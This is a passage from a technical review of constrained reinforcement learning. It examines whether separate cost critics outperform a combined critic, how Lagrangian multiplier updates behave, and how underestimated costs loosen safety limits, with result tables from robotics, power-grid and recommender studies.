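| 33 buses, three cost critics | 0.25 ± 0.04 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 1.13 ± 0.14 | 1,382.4 ± 38.9 |
| 69 buses, one cost critic | 0.88 ± 0.14 | 0.79 ± 0.12 | 1.28 ± 0.16 | 3,118.4 ± 148.7 |
| 69 buses, three cost critics | 0.52 ± 0.09 | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 1.15 ± 0.14 | 3,060.7 ± 135.2 |

With three cost critics instead of one combined critic, the size of voltage violations was 52% lower on the smaller grid and 41% lower on the larger one. There were also 36% fewer violations on the smaller grid and 24% fewer on the larger. Operating costs were about 2% lower on both grids, so the improvement didn't come from spending more, although that difference is well within the spread.

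The paper doesn't specify whether the spreads are across runs or episodes. If they are standard deviations across the five runs, the drop in violation size is nearly seven times its standard error on the smaller grid and nearly five times on the larger. The drop in line overload is only 0.8 and 1.4 times its standard error, respectively, so it could easily be chance. Overload also changed little when the researchers removed various parts of the state encoder, staying between 1.13 and 1.15 on the smaller grid.

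In the other experiments, when the researchers kept three cost critics but removed all the built-in electrical knowledge from the encoder, the size of violations was 0.53 on the smaller grid and 0.82 on the larger. Merging the critics did about as much harm, with violations of 0.52 and 0.88. CPO with the full encoder did worse than either, at 0.70 and 1.06, which suggests that the update rule can matter at least as much as the critics.

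The results compare the two versions' violations only with each other, so they show which version was safer but not whether either one met its cost limits.

### What the single critic learned to predict

It is less clear why three critics did better. The single critic may have learned either a plain sum of the costs or a sum weighted by the multipliers, and each suggests a different explanation.

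With a plain sum, the number of violations would outweigh their total size. In the single-critic version's test results on the smaller grid, the number is about 11 times the total size. The policy would then gain little from shrinking a violation without eliminating it. The results fit this explanation, since three critics made violations shallower as well as rarer. The average depth of a violation (total size divided by number) was 9.0% of nominal voltage with one critic and 6.8% with three on the smaller grid, and 11.1% and 8.7% on the larger grid. But a designer could correct this kind of mismatch by rescaling the costs, without adding critics.

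Normalisation would cause a different problem for a weighted sum. With three critics, the published algorithm standardises each advantage over the batch before applying the multipliers, so doubling the multipliers doubles the penalty. If a single critic predicts the weighted total, the multipliers are already in the advantage when the algorithm standardises it. Doubling all three multipliers then doubles both the advantage and its standard deviation, so the standardised value stays the same. Unless the algorithm applies another weight afterwards, a growing violation can't strengthen the penalty relative to the reward.

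Target drift can occur only if the critic's target is a weighted sum, and a rough calculation suggests that any drift here was small. With one cost critic, the smaller grid had about 0.19 voltage violations per time step in testing, or a discounted total of about 18 per day. Even with a limit of 0, a learning rate of 0.0005 would raise the multiplier by only 0.009 per update. After 500 such updates the multiplier would be 4.5, and the next update would change it by 0.2%. A critic that closes 5% of the gap to its target per update would then be about 4% behind the target. Violations were probably more common early in training, when the multipliers could move faster, but a 4% error is unlikely to double the size of the violations by the end. Scale or normalisation seems a more likely explanation.

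(As printed, the equations also use the standardised advantages to build the critics' training targets. Since these advantages average zero over a batch, nothing would move a critic's average prediction towards the average observed cost. This may be only a slip in the notation, and it would affect both versions.)

Two variants of the experiment would help separate these explanations. One would keep three critics but add the weighted advantages before standardising them, to test whether the order of normalisation matters. The other would give the single critic costs of similar size, to test whether scale matters.

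### An earlier result from the same researchers

*Why Dedicated Critics* (ICML 2026) reports a starker outcome. In a realistic power-system environment with several constraints, the version with dedicated critics satisfied the constraints and the version with a mixed critic did not. The paper also defines its combined design more clearly than the battery study does, describing it as one estimator for the mixed penalty term of all the constraints. The comparison therefore tests a mixed critic, not a plain sum.

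It is hard to judge the size of the effect from this kind of result. If the limit is 2, a policy with a cost of 1.98 satisfies it and one with a cost of 2.02 fails, although the two are almost equally safe. The researchers also report that separate critics learned more stably, as their proof about target drift would suggest.

The two studies are not independent evidence. Chenghao Huang, Yue Yang and Hao Wang wrote both, the battery study takes its critic design from the earlier paper, and both test it on power systems. The way the group sets limits, scales costs or tunes the baseline could affect both results. A replication by other researchers on a different kind of problem would add more evidence than a third test on a power grid.

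### Two critics for a humanoid robot

Yardımcı (2026), in *Critic Architecture Matters*, reports large gains in a robotics comparison. Yardımcı trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk while reaching for targets with its right arm, using one policy for its legs and another for its arm. In the combined design, a single critic observes both and predicts the total reward for walking and reaching. In the separate design, the leg policy has a critic for the walking reward and the arm policy has one for the reaching reward. A third version also has two critics, plus five measures to stop the robot from collecting rewards for reaches without real movement.

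Each robot was tested for 3,000 steps while standing and another 3,000 while walking. A reach counted as valid if the hand moved at least 10 cm and came within 6 cm of the target in 150 steps.

| Measure | One critic | Two critics | Two critics with extra measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reaches, standing | 53.8% | 65.2% | 60.9% |
| Average steps to reach, standing | 22.6 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Valid reaches, walking | 51.1% | 63.1% | 56.2% |
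| Average steps to reach, walking | 16.4 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

The difference in speed is large, but the versions differ in more than their critics. The arm policy has 12 outputs in the single-critic version and only five in the others. Yardımcı acknowledges this but argues that the critics are still the most likely cause, because the five joints are a subset of the 12. However, the seven extra outputs could also slow learning, because PPO limits how much the probability of the whole action can change in an update, and random changes in those outputs can use up part of that limit. Both fast versions have two critics and five outputs, so either difference could explain their speed.

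The two versions also have different objectives. A Lagrangian algorithm with separate critics adds their advantages back together, so the policy is trained on every signal. In the humanoid's two-critic design, the arm policy never receives the walking reward, so it isn't penalized if a quick swing of the arm unbalances the robot. The linearity relation doesn't apply here, and even perfect critics would give the two designs different updates. This may explain why the arm's actions were about twice as large with two critics (average magnitude 2.54, compared with 1.22). Yardımcı's explanation is that the walking reward suppresses useful arm movements when a single critic estimates the total. The single-critic arm may also have moved less because it had to help keep the robot upright.

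The test is also small. The standing results correspond to 21 valid reaches in 39 attempts for the single critic and 43 in 66 for two critics. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time. The two-critic policy made twice as many valid reaches per 1,000 steps (14.3 compared with 7.0), which Yardımcı attributes to its speed. But each attempt that runs out of time takes 150 steps, and such attempts took up at least 80% of the steps in both standing tests. If the single-critic policy had been as fast as the two-critic one but had run out of time as often as it did, its figure would have risen only to about 8. Most of the doubling therefore comes from the two-critic policy running out of time less often, in 18 of 66 attempts compared with 16 of 39.

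Each version had only one training run. The first two versions trained on a course with 13 levels, numbered 0 to 12. The single-critic robot reached level 10, and the two-critic robot reached level 12. Whatever caused the difference in speed, it appeared only when all the robots took the same test, although they looked similar on the usual training measures.

### A recommender system with mixed results

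A comparison from short-video recommendation comes closer to isolating the effect of the critics, and its results partly favour the combined one. In *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023) tried to maximise watch time while maintaining other responses, such as likes, comments and shares. They argue for separate critics because different responses may need different discount factors, and because frequent responses may drown out rare ones in a single estimate.

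To check the second reason, Cai and colleagues trained value models on one day of data from a video platform, using a discount factor of 0.95. One model predicted the sum of watch time and interactions. Two others predicted watch time and interactions separately, and their predictions were then added. This total had a 0.19% higher correlation with observed watch time than the single model's prediction, and a 0.14% higher correlation with observed interactions. Cai and colleagues consider an improvement of 0.1% significant on their platform.

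The data and the weights stay fixed in this test, so target drift can't occur, and by the linearity relation exact models would give identical totals. The gain must therefore come from how the networks learn, or from having two of them. It is tiny, and the paper doesn't report how much it varies between training runs.

A second experiment used the critics to train policies. The researchers compared a baseline, Tessler and colleagues' RCPO, which has one mixed critic, with a version that has a critic for each response and weights the critics' outputs with the multipliers. Both learned from KuaiRand, a public dataset with 68 million recorded video views. The researchers estimated how a policy would perform by reweighting the recorded responses by how much more or less often the policy would have chosen each video.

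| Response | One mixed critic | Separate critics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time (main goal) | 13.07 | 13.00 | −0.5% |
| Clicks | 0.5510 | 0.5519 | +0.2% |
| Likes (×10⁻²) | 1.386 | 1.367 | −1.4% |
| Comments (×10⁻³) | 3.628 | 3.413 | −5.9% |
| "Hate" responses (×10⁻⁴, lower is better) | 2.951 | 2.108 | −28.6% |

Separate critics greatly reduced "hate" responses, which users give to say they dislike a video. But the mixed critic did better on watch time, likes and comments. A second way of scoring the policies gave similar results. Separate critics lowered "hate" responses by about 10% but did worse on the other four measures, including a 1% loss of watch time and a 4% loss of likes.

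Cai and colleagues take the drop in "hate" responses as evidence for separate critics, because these are the rarest responses in the data, at about one in 2,100 views. But comments, which are also rare at one in 420, fell rather than improved, so rarity alone doesn't predict which responses benefit. Separate critics may have moved the policy to a different trade-off, as a larger weight on "hate" responses would have done. The paper describes the multipliers in such methods as set in advance, and the comparison has no limit that a policy must meet. A fairer test would adjust the multipliers until both versions had the same rate of "hate" responses and then compare their watch time.

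A smaller experiment with hotel reviews slightly favoured separate critics. They scored higher than the mixed critic on six of eight ratings, the same on one and lower on one. The differences were at most 0.04 points, again reported without a measure of spread.

The live test on the platform compared RCPO with the researchers' full method, which trains a policy for the other responses and then trains the main policy to increase watch time while staying close to the earlier one. Against the platform's existing system, RCPO raised watch time by 0.31% and lowered shares by 0.71%, while the full method raised watch time by 0.38% and shares by 3.38%. The result is valuable because it comes from real users, but it doesn't isolate the effect of separate critics. The full method changes how the policy learns as well as what the critics estimate, and the test didn't include RCPO with separate critics.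 In the offline experiment on videos, the full method beat that version of RCPO on every measure, so much of its advantage probably comes from the way it trains the policy.

### Robot hands and generated images

Two studies outside power systems compare one combined estimate with several separate ones, using the same rewards for both. Neither study has cost limits or multipliers that change during training.

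In *SLIM*, Emukpere, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to discover useful ways of moving a cube on a table. One reward encouraged the hand to approach the cube, another encouraged varied movements, and a third subtracted 1 whenever the robot broke a safety rule. The researchers compared their main version, which had three critics, with a single critic trained on the sum of the rewards and another trained on the sum after rescaling each reward to a similar size. Using four random seeds, they measured how many of 125 small boxes in the workspace the cube passed through and how often the robot was in a safe state.

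With three critics, the robot learned to grasp the cube and lift it in many directions. It was as safe as the safest earlier method and moved the cube through much more of the workspace. With a single critic on the plain sum, the robot learned some grasping but with less variety, and with a single critic on the rescaled rewards, it mostly failed to grasp. Only the skills learned with separate critics were useful for both later tasks, moving the cube to a given position and turning it to a given orientation.

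The rescaled version is a sensible but incomplete attempt to rule out differences in scale. It standardises the rewards at each step, whereas the version with three critics standardises the advantages, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose two rewards each change by 1, but the reward for being near the cube lasts 100 steps and a safety violation lasts one. Their discounted effects at γ = 0.99 are about 63 and 1. Standardising the advantages would give both signals a similar influence on the policy, while summing the rewards would preserve the gap. The comparison therefore changes both the critics and the order of normalisation, as the battery study may also do.

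The safety critic in this experiment combines several constraints. Its signal records only whether the robot broke any of the rules on joint positions, joint speeds, self-collisions, hand speed and workspace limits. The result supports separating the safety critic from the task critic, but it doesn't show whether different kinds of harm should have separate critics.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compares a multi-head critic with a single-head one on image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step. Both versions use the image model itself as a shared trunk, but one has a small head for each of three rewards and the other has a single head for all of them. The rewards measure how well an image matches its text, how much people would probably like it, and whether it contains the requested objects. Separate heads did better on all three.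 The researchers suggest that separate heads reduce interference and cope better with rewards that differ in scale and meaning.

This result, from a quite different setting, is further evidence that separate prediction can help even when the multipliers don't change. The walking-robot study with six reward heads also suggested this. But image rewards don't measure how often a policy will exceed a limit, and average scores can improve on every reward while rare failures become more frequent.

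### Controls and contrary results

Good evidence for separate critics should include cases where they make no difference. Liu and colleagues included one in their study of policies that train in several environments. They gave the critic one head for each of two levels of a simple task in which a cart balances a pole. When gravity was 10 in one level and 50 in the other, the two heads learned different values, and a shared critic learned values between theirs. When the levels were identical, the heads' values did not differ systematically, so the extra heads did not produce a difference by themselves.

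A study of cost critics could include a similar control, with constant multipliers and costs of similar size. If separate critics still reduced violations by half, target drift could not be the reason. Researchers could then vary how fast the multipliers change. If drift is the cause, the gap between separate and combined critics should grow as the multipliers change faster. None of the comparisons of cost critics reports such a test.

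There is limited evidence against separate critics. A mixed critic gave more watch time and more comments on KuaiRand, and separate cost critics brought no clear improvement in line overload on either power grid. Other null results may have gone unpublished. In all of these studies, the researchers' own method uses separate estimates, so they had more reason to tune that version than the combined one.

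| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Training runs, where known | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | State encoder, policy network, multiplier update, training and testing | One or three cost critics, and possibly the cost weights and order of normalisation | 5 | Three critics had fewer and smaller voltage violations, for reasons that remain unclear |
| *Why Dedicated Critics* | The constrained power-system problem | Mixed or dedicated critics | | The choice of critic can decide whether a policy meets its constraints |
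| Yardımcı | Robot, arm observations and final test | Critics, the reward each policy receives, number of arm outputs and training level | 1 | The whole two-critic system reached faster, but the critics may not be the cause |
| Cai and colleagues, value prediction | Data, weights and discount factor | One joint model or two separate ones | | Separate models predicted slightly better with no target drift |
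| Cai and colleagues, policies trained on KuaiRand | Dataset, basic algorithm and scoring | One mixed critic or one per response | | Separate critics can improve a rare response and worsen others |
| Emukpere and colleagues | Robot, three rewards and PPO | One or three critics, and the stage of normalisation | 4 | Separating safety from the task can help when there are no cost limits |
| *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* | Image model and three rewards | One shared head or three heads | | Separate heads can help a shared network predict several rewards |
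| Liu and colleagues, cart and pole | Policy network, sampling and PPO | One shared value or one head per level | | Extra heads have no systematic effect when the levels are identical |

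## Setting the penalty weights and finding failures

A Lagrangian algorithm also depends on the rule that sets its multipliers. The rule needs an estimate of how far each cost is from its limit. If a critic supplies a wrong estimate, the penalty can shrink while the agent is exceeding the limit.

### Turning violations into multipliers

The basic update adds η(J_k − d_k) to multiplier k. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares this to integral control, since the multiplier is in effect a running total of past violations. It reacts late because it keeps growing until the cost is back at its limit. By then it may be too large, which makes the policy needlessly cautious until the multiplier shrinks.

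The PID update of Stooke and colleagues (the letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative) adds two faster terms:

λ_k = max(0, K_P ξ_k + K_I I_k + K_D Δ_k)

Here ξ_k = J_k − d_k is the latest violation, I_k is the running total of violations, and Δ_k is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three gains K. Suppose the gains on these terms are 1, 0.1 and 2 respectively, and the warehouse robot has been 1 over its collision limit for ten updates, with a rise of 0.2 at the last one. The multiplier is then 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4, whereas the running total alone would give 1. Once the cost is back at the limit, the first and last terms become zero and the multiplier immediately drops to 1.

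Newer rules have the same aim. *PPO-EAL* (2026) also penalises the cost's rate of change. According to the paper's analysis, this damps oscillation without changing the solutions the algorithm can settle on. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the combined disturbance acting on the cost and compensates for it. The basic and PID updates are special cases of this method. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) keeps the basic update but adds a temporary penalty to the policy update while the cost exceeds its limit. The penalty is weaker where a small change in the policy changes the cost a lot, which reduces overshooting.

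Rules that change the multiplier quickly make separate critics more attractive, because these rules increase target drift in a mixed critic. With a proportional gain of K_P = 1, an increase of 1 in the measured cost raises the multiplier by 1 in a single update.

### Measured or predicted costs

The simplest way to estimate J_k is to average the costs of recent episodes. This estimate is unbiased for the policy that produced the episodes, but noisy. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 3, an average over 20 episodes has a standard error of about 0.7. In off-policy algorithms, most of the episodes in the buffer also come from older policies, so many of these algorithms instead use the cost critic's prediction for the current policy.

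The critic's predicted cost and the cost limit must be in the same units. Safety Gym's usual limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 is an undiscounted total. At γ = 0.99, it corresponds to a discounted cost of about 2.5, so if the code compares a critic's output of 4 with 25, a policy that is far over its limit will appear to be well under it.

Measuring the costs protects the multipliers from critic errors. A designer has to take these measurements with a mixed critic and can choose to take them with separate critics.

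### How an underestimate loosens a limit

Suppose the robot's true collision cost is 2.4 and its limit is 2, but the critic predicts 1.7. With η = 0.1, the multiplier should rise by 0.04, but it falls by 0.03. It keeps falling until the prediction reaches 2 or the multiplier reaches zero. If the critic is still 0.7 too low when the prediction reaches 2, the true cost is 2.7. A constant underestimate of b therefore has the same effect as raising the limit from d_k to d_k + b.

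The same error in a reward critic would do much less harm. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a reward estimate can be far off and still improve the policy if it ranks the actions correctly, whereas the multiplier update compares the cost estimate with a fixed number.

Cost critics tend to underestimate costs because the policy update favors actions with low predicted costs, and some of those predictions are low only by chance. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 4 or 6. The smaller estimate averages 4.5. TD learning then passes the error back to earlier states. At γ = 0.99, an underestimate of 0.01 added at every step builds up to about 1.

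Wu and colleagues compared the cost critic's estimates in a Lagrangian version of SAC with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. The estimates were far too low, and the agent often exceeded its cost limit. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found the same bias in CPO and the PID Lagrangian method, using 1,000 episodes to estimate each true value. Minimisation explains the bias less well in those two methods, because their critics learn from the actions the agent actually took. Slow learning could also contribute, because a new critic's predictions usually start near zero.

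### Adding caution to the estimates

In their method, CAL, Wu and colleagues train several cost critics from different starting weights and estimate the cost as the mean of the critics' predictions plus k standard deviations. If three critics predict 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9, the mean is 1.7 and the standard deviation is 0.16. With k = 2, the estimate is 2.03, just above the limit of 2, so the multiplier rises. CAL also adds a quadratic penalty that strengthens the policy's response to a violation while the multiplier is still too low.

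With k = 0, violations were much more common, and on two of the three tasks tested the agent never settled within its limit. A large k reduced the reward. Without the quadratic penalty, costs and rewards oscillated severely.

CAL also did well on an advertising platform that could update its bidding policy only once a week. Over four weeks and 204.8 million bidding records, it brought in at least 1.5 times as much each week in advertiser payments as the next best method. In the last week, it still missed advertisers' return-on-investment targets in 17.26% of cases, compared with 19.50% for the next best method.

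*Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (Qu, Ma and Wu, 2024) uses two cost estimates. It trains the policy with a critic that estimates long-run cost, and adjusts the multiplier with a second network that predicts only the cost of the next step. The second network's task is easier because its target is an observed cost, which doesn't include the network's own predictions.

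Qu and colleagues tested this on simulated grids where each agent controls one solar inverter. The full method kept every voltage in range on nearly all time steps with 33 or 141 buses, and on about 90% with 322. When the long-run critic drove the multiplier instead, the agents gained good control midway through training and then lost it, which the researchers attribute to the critic underestimating costs. Control was worse on all three grids when the one-step estimate guided the policy. Policy updates have to account for later costs, while an unbiased average is mostly enough for updating the multiplier. The one-step estimate can also be too low, because it averages over states in the replay buffer, and the current policy may visit dangerous states more often than earlier policies did.

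Adding the same amount to every cost estimate works less well than adding an extra cost that depends on the state. Gao and colleagues store recent unsafe states and add an extra cost in states that resemble them, adjusting its size based on observed costs. This led to fewer violations than existing methods. When they replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, the reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

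*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) explains that uniform caution can backfire because it inflates or flattens the predicted costs, which gives the policy update little information about which direction is safer. The paper's Uncertain Safety Critic adds caution mainly where the critic is uncertain, and doubles that caution where the predicted cost is above average. The table shows reward followed by cost.

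| Task (cost limit) | Standard critic | Uniformly cautious critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car to goal, level 1 (1) | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| Car to goal, level 2 (5) | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| Car to button, level 1 (5) | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| Car to button, level 2 (5) | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
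| Robot arm (5) | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| Half-cheetah (0.1) | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The new critic had the highest reward of the three on four tasks. In the second car-to-goal task, its error in the slope of the cost was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for the standard critic and 1.95 for the uniformly cautious one. But the new critic met the cost limit on only two of the six tasks, no more than the standard critic did. The paper's reported reduction of about 40% in violations is easy to misread. On the first button task, the cost was 37% lower than for an agent with no safety critic, but still above the limit.

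### Why one limit is not enough for a comparison

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) found that the better multiplier update can depend on the cost limit. The experiments used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, each with one cost. Spoor and colleagues first trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers to map the reward available at each level of cost. They then compared the basic gradient update with a PID update at two limits per task, using ten seeds.

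On five tasks, which update was better depended on the cost limit. The better update here is the one with the higher reward among those that met the limit on average. The table shows reward followed by cost.

| Task (tight limit, loose limit) | Gradient, tight | PID, tight | Gradient, loose | PID, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (10, 25) | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
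| Button (10, 25) | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| Push (10, 25) | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |
| Hopper (25, 400) | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 | 1,683 / 358 | 1,713 / 347 |
| Ant (25, 400) | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 |

Several of these wins are unreliable. On the button task with the loose limit, PID's mean cost is 24.9 with a standard deviation of 8.4, so many individual runs must have exceeded the limit of 25.

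The settings may also have favoured one rule. Spoor and colleagues tested a single set of PID gains, with K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and K_D at zero, but used a gradient step size of 0.035. If the printed values are correct, the gradient rule accumulates violations 350 times faster than the PID rule. On a task where a robot must reach a goal, the PID update earned a reward of 24.7 at a cost of 30.8, above the limit of 25. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests on what appears to be the same task and limit, the PID update earned only 6.4 at a cost of 25.1. The gradient update earned about 22 in both studies, so PID tuning probably explains much of the difference between the two PID results.

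The study's lesson applies to critics, although the study didn't compare them. In the earlier example where the first cost contributes 8√J_1 to the reward, the optimal multiplier is 1.26 at a limit of 10 and 4 at a limit of 1. An error of the same size in the cost critic therefore shifts the policy update about three times as much under the tighter limit. A difference between two critic designs could be clear under a tight limit but go unnoticed under a loose one.

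### A multiplier for every state

Some designers want the limit to hold from every starting state, which amounts to a separate constraint for each state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single multiplier makes the policy too cautious in safe regions and leaves it unsafe in dangerous ones. They train a neural network that outputs a multiplier λ(s) for each state s.

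One critic is enough for the many constraints here because they all concern the same cost, so a single function V_c(s) provides the violation in every state. But the designer can no longer avoid critic errors by measuring episode costs, since few states recur often enough to give a reliable average. Zhang and colleagues train two cost critics and use the larger prediction to guard against underestimating the cost.

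A mixed critic, trained on the reward minus λ(s)c, can give the wrong penalty here because it weights each cost by the multiplier of the state where the cost occurs, instead of the state being evaluated. Suppose the multiplier is 5 in the main aisle and 1 in the side corridor, and a robot in the aisle is about to incur a cost of 1 in the corridor. Ignoring discounting, the penalty in the aisle should be 5 × 1 = 5, but the mixed critic gives 1.

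The usual gradient update is also unreliable for a multiplier network, because adjusting the weights for one state changes the output in others. Suppose the network is linear, with features (1, 0) in a dangerous state and (0.8, 0.6) in a safe one. The dangerous state is 2 over the limit and the safe state is 0.5 under it. With a step size of 1, averaging over the two states changes the weights by

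½ [ 2 × (1, 0) − 0.5 × (0.8, 0.6) ] = (0.8, −0.15)

The multiplier correctly rises by 0.8 in the dangerous state, but it also rises by 0.55 in the safe state, where it should fall.

Zhang and colleagues' method, ALaM, first computes the multiplier each state ought to have,

target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρ (V_c(s) − d))

where ρ sets the step size, and then trains the network to match these targets. With ρ = 1 and both multipliers starting at 0, the targets are 2 and 0, and the linear network can match both exactly. The method also adds a quadratic penalty to the policy update, as CAL does.

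On eight tasks with five seeds, ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost. A version that kept the quadratic penalty but trained the multiplier network with gradient updates instead of targets oscillated more, which supports the use of targets. The convergence proof is weaker support because it assumes that the network can represent the multipliers exactly and that each cost is convex in the policy.

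### A test procedure

A designer can find out whether separate critics help on a particular problem with a fairly small set of measurements and runs.

1. Log every measured cost J_k against its limit d_k, including in runs that train on a pooled limit. Belouadah and colleagues also record how often the average cost is over the limit after the first 30% of training, how many epochs each violation lasts, and how much reward the policy keeps while it recovers.
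2. Measure each critic's error in cost units, as its average prediction at the start of an episode minus the observed discounted cost. If that cost has a standard deviation of 5, the average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.5, and 1,000 episodes reduce it to 0.16. For a mixed critic, combine the measured returns using both the current multipliers and those from some updates ago. If its predictions match the older combination better, the critic is suffering from target drift.
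3. Log every multiplier at every update, together with the violation estimate that moved it.
4. Repeat the comparison at two or more limits per cost, including one where tightening the limit costs a lot of reward and one where it costs little. Spoor and colleagues recommend 15 and 40 for the goal task, for example.
5. Give each design about the same number of parameters and the same number of tuning trials. A single critic may need wider layers to match the total size of several.

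The main experiment then varies the number of limits and the number of critics independently. With two costs, it has four versions.

| | One cost critic | Two cost critics |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled limit | Learns c_1 + c_2, and one multiplier weights its advantage | Learn c_1 and c_2, and the same multiplier weights both advantages |
| Two limits | Learns λ_1 c_1 + λ_2 c_2, with multipliers set by measured costs | Learn c_1 and c_2, and each multiplier weights its own advantage |

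All four versions should have a separate reward critic, use measured costs for the multipliers, and combine the advantages before normalising them. Comparing the rows then shows the effect of the limits, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the critics.

The top row has no target drift because the multiplier stays outside the critics' targets. If two critics reduce violations by 10% in the top row and by 40% in the bottom row, moving multipliers are a likely cause of the extra improvement. Repeating the bottom row with the multipliers frozen at their final values would test this.

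The bottom-left version isn't well defined for CPO and barrier methods, for costs with different discount factors, or for multipliers that vary by state. In those cases, the designer can compare only the other three versions.

### Failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|
| One cost hidden behind another | The total cost is steady or falling while one J_k rises |
| A critic that always predicts zero | Its average error is low, but its predictions don't rise before accidents |
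| A limit loosened by underestimation | λ_k falls while the measured J_k is above d_k |
| An oscillating multiplier | λ_k and J_k rise and fall in cycles, with λ_k peaking later |
| Too much caution | J_k stays well below d_k while λ_k remains positive |

Even when the limits are separate, a signal can be hidden if a mixed critic or a shared trunk learns mostly about the largest signal. The reward can suffer too. *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested 24 Safety Gym configurations in which one value estimate covered both reward and costs. Two common methods usually earned high reward only when they nearly ignored the costs, and otherwise tended to give the costs too much weight early in training. The paper attributes this to estimation errors that affect reward and costs unequally, and to agents focusing on whichever they can most easily change at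 first.

Rare costs can make a useless critic look accurate. If the true value is 1 in 1% of states and 0 elsewhere, a critic that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of only 0.01. Comparing the critic's predictions in the steps before recorded accidents with its predictions elsewhere can help reveal the problem. An ensemble may not reveal it, because if every critic predicts zero, there is no spread between predictions to make the estimate more cautious. Wu and colleagues noticed something similar on a task with sparse costs, where even their cautious estimate did not overestimate the cost early in training.

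A cost that is almost always 1 is just as uninformative. For voltage control, Qu and colleagues first used a cost of 1 whenever any bus was out of range. This worked on the 33-bus grid but failed on the 141-bus and 322-bus grids. A graded cost, which dropped to 0.5 when at least 90% of the buses were in range, worked best overall.

The timing of an oscillation helps to identify its cause. The basic update raises the multiplier whenever the estimated cost is above the limit, so in a true cycle the multiplier peaks just as that cost falls back through the limit. Random noise doesn't produce this regular delay. If the delay is present, a smaller step size or some proportional control may help.

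A policy is often too cautious because several safety margins add up. Suppose nine costs each have a multiplier of 1, their critics' errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate includes a margin of two standard deviations. The margins add up to 18. The standard deviation of the total is 3, so a two-standard-deviation margin on the total would be 6. A designer can reduce the excess in the policy update by adding the weighted costs within each ensemble member and then computing one margin for the total, while keeping individual margins for checking the limits.

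If training has settled and a multiplier stays positive while its measured cost is well below the limit, the cost estimate used to update it is probably too high. Removing the margins one at a time will show which one is causing the error.
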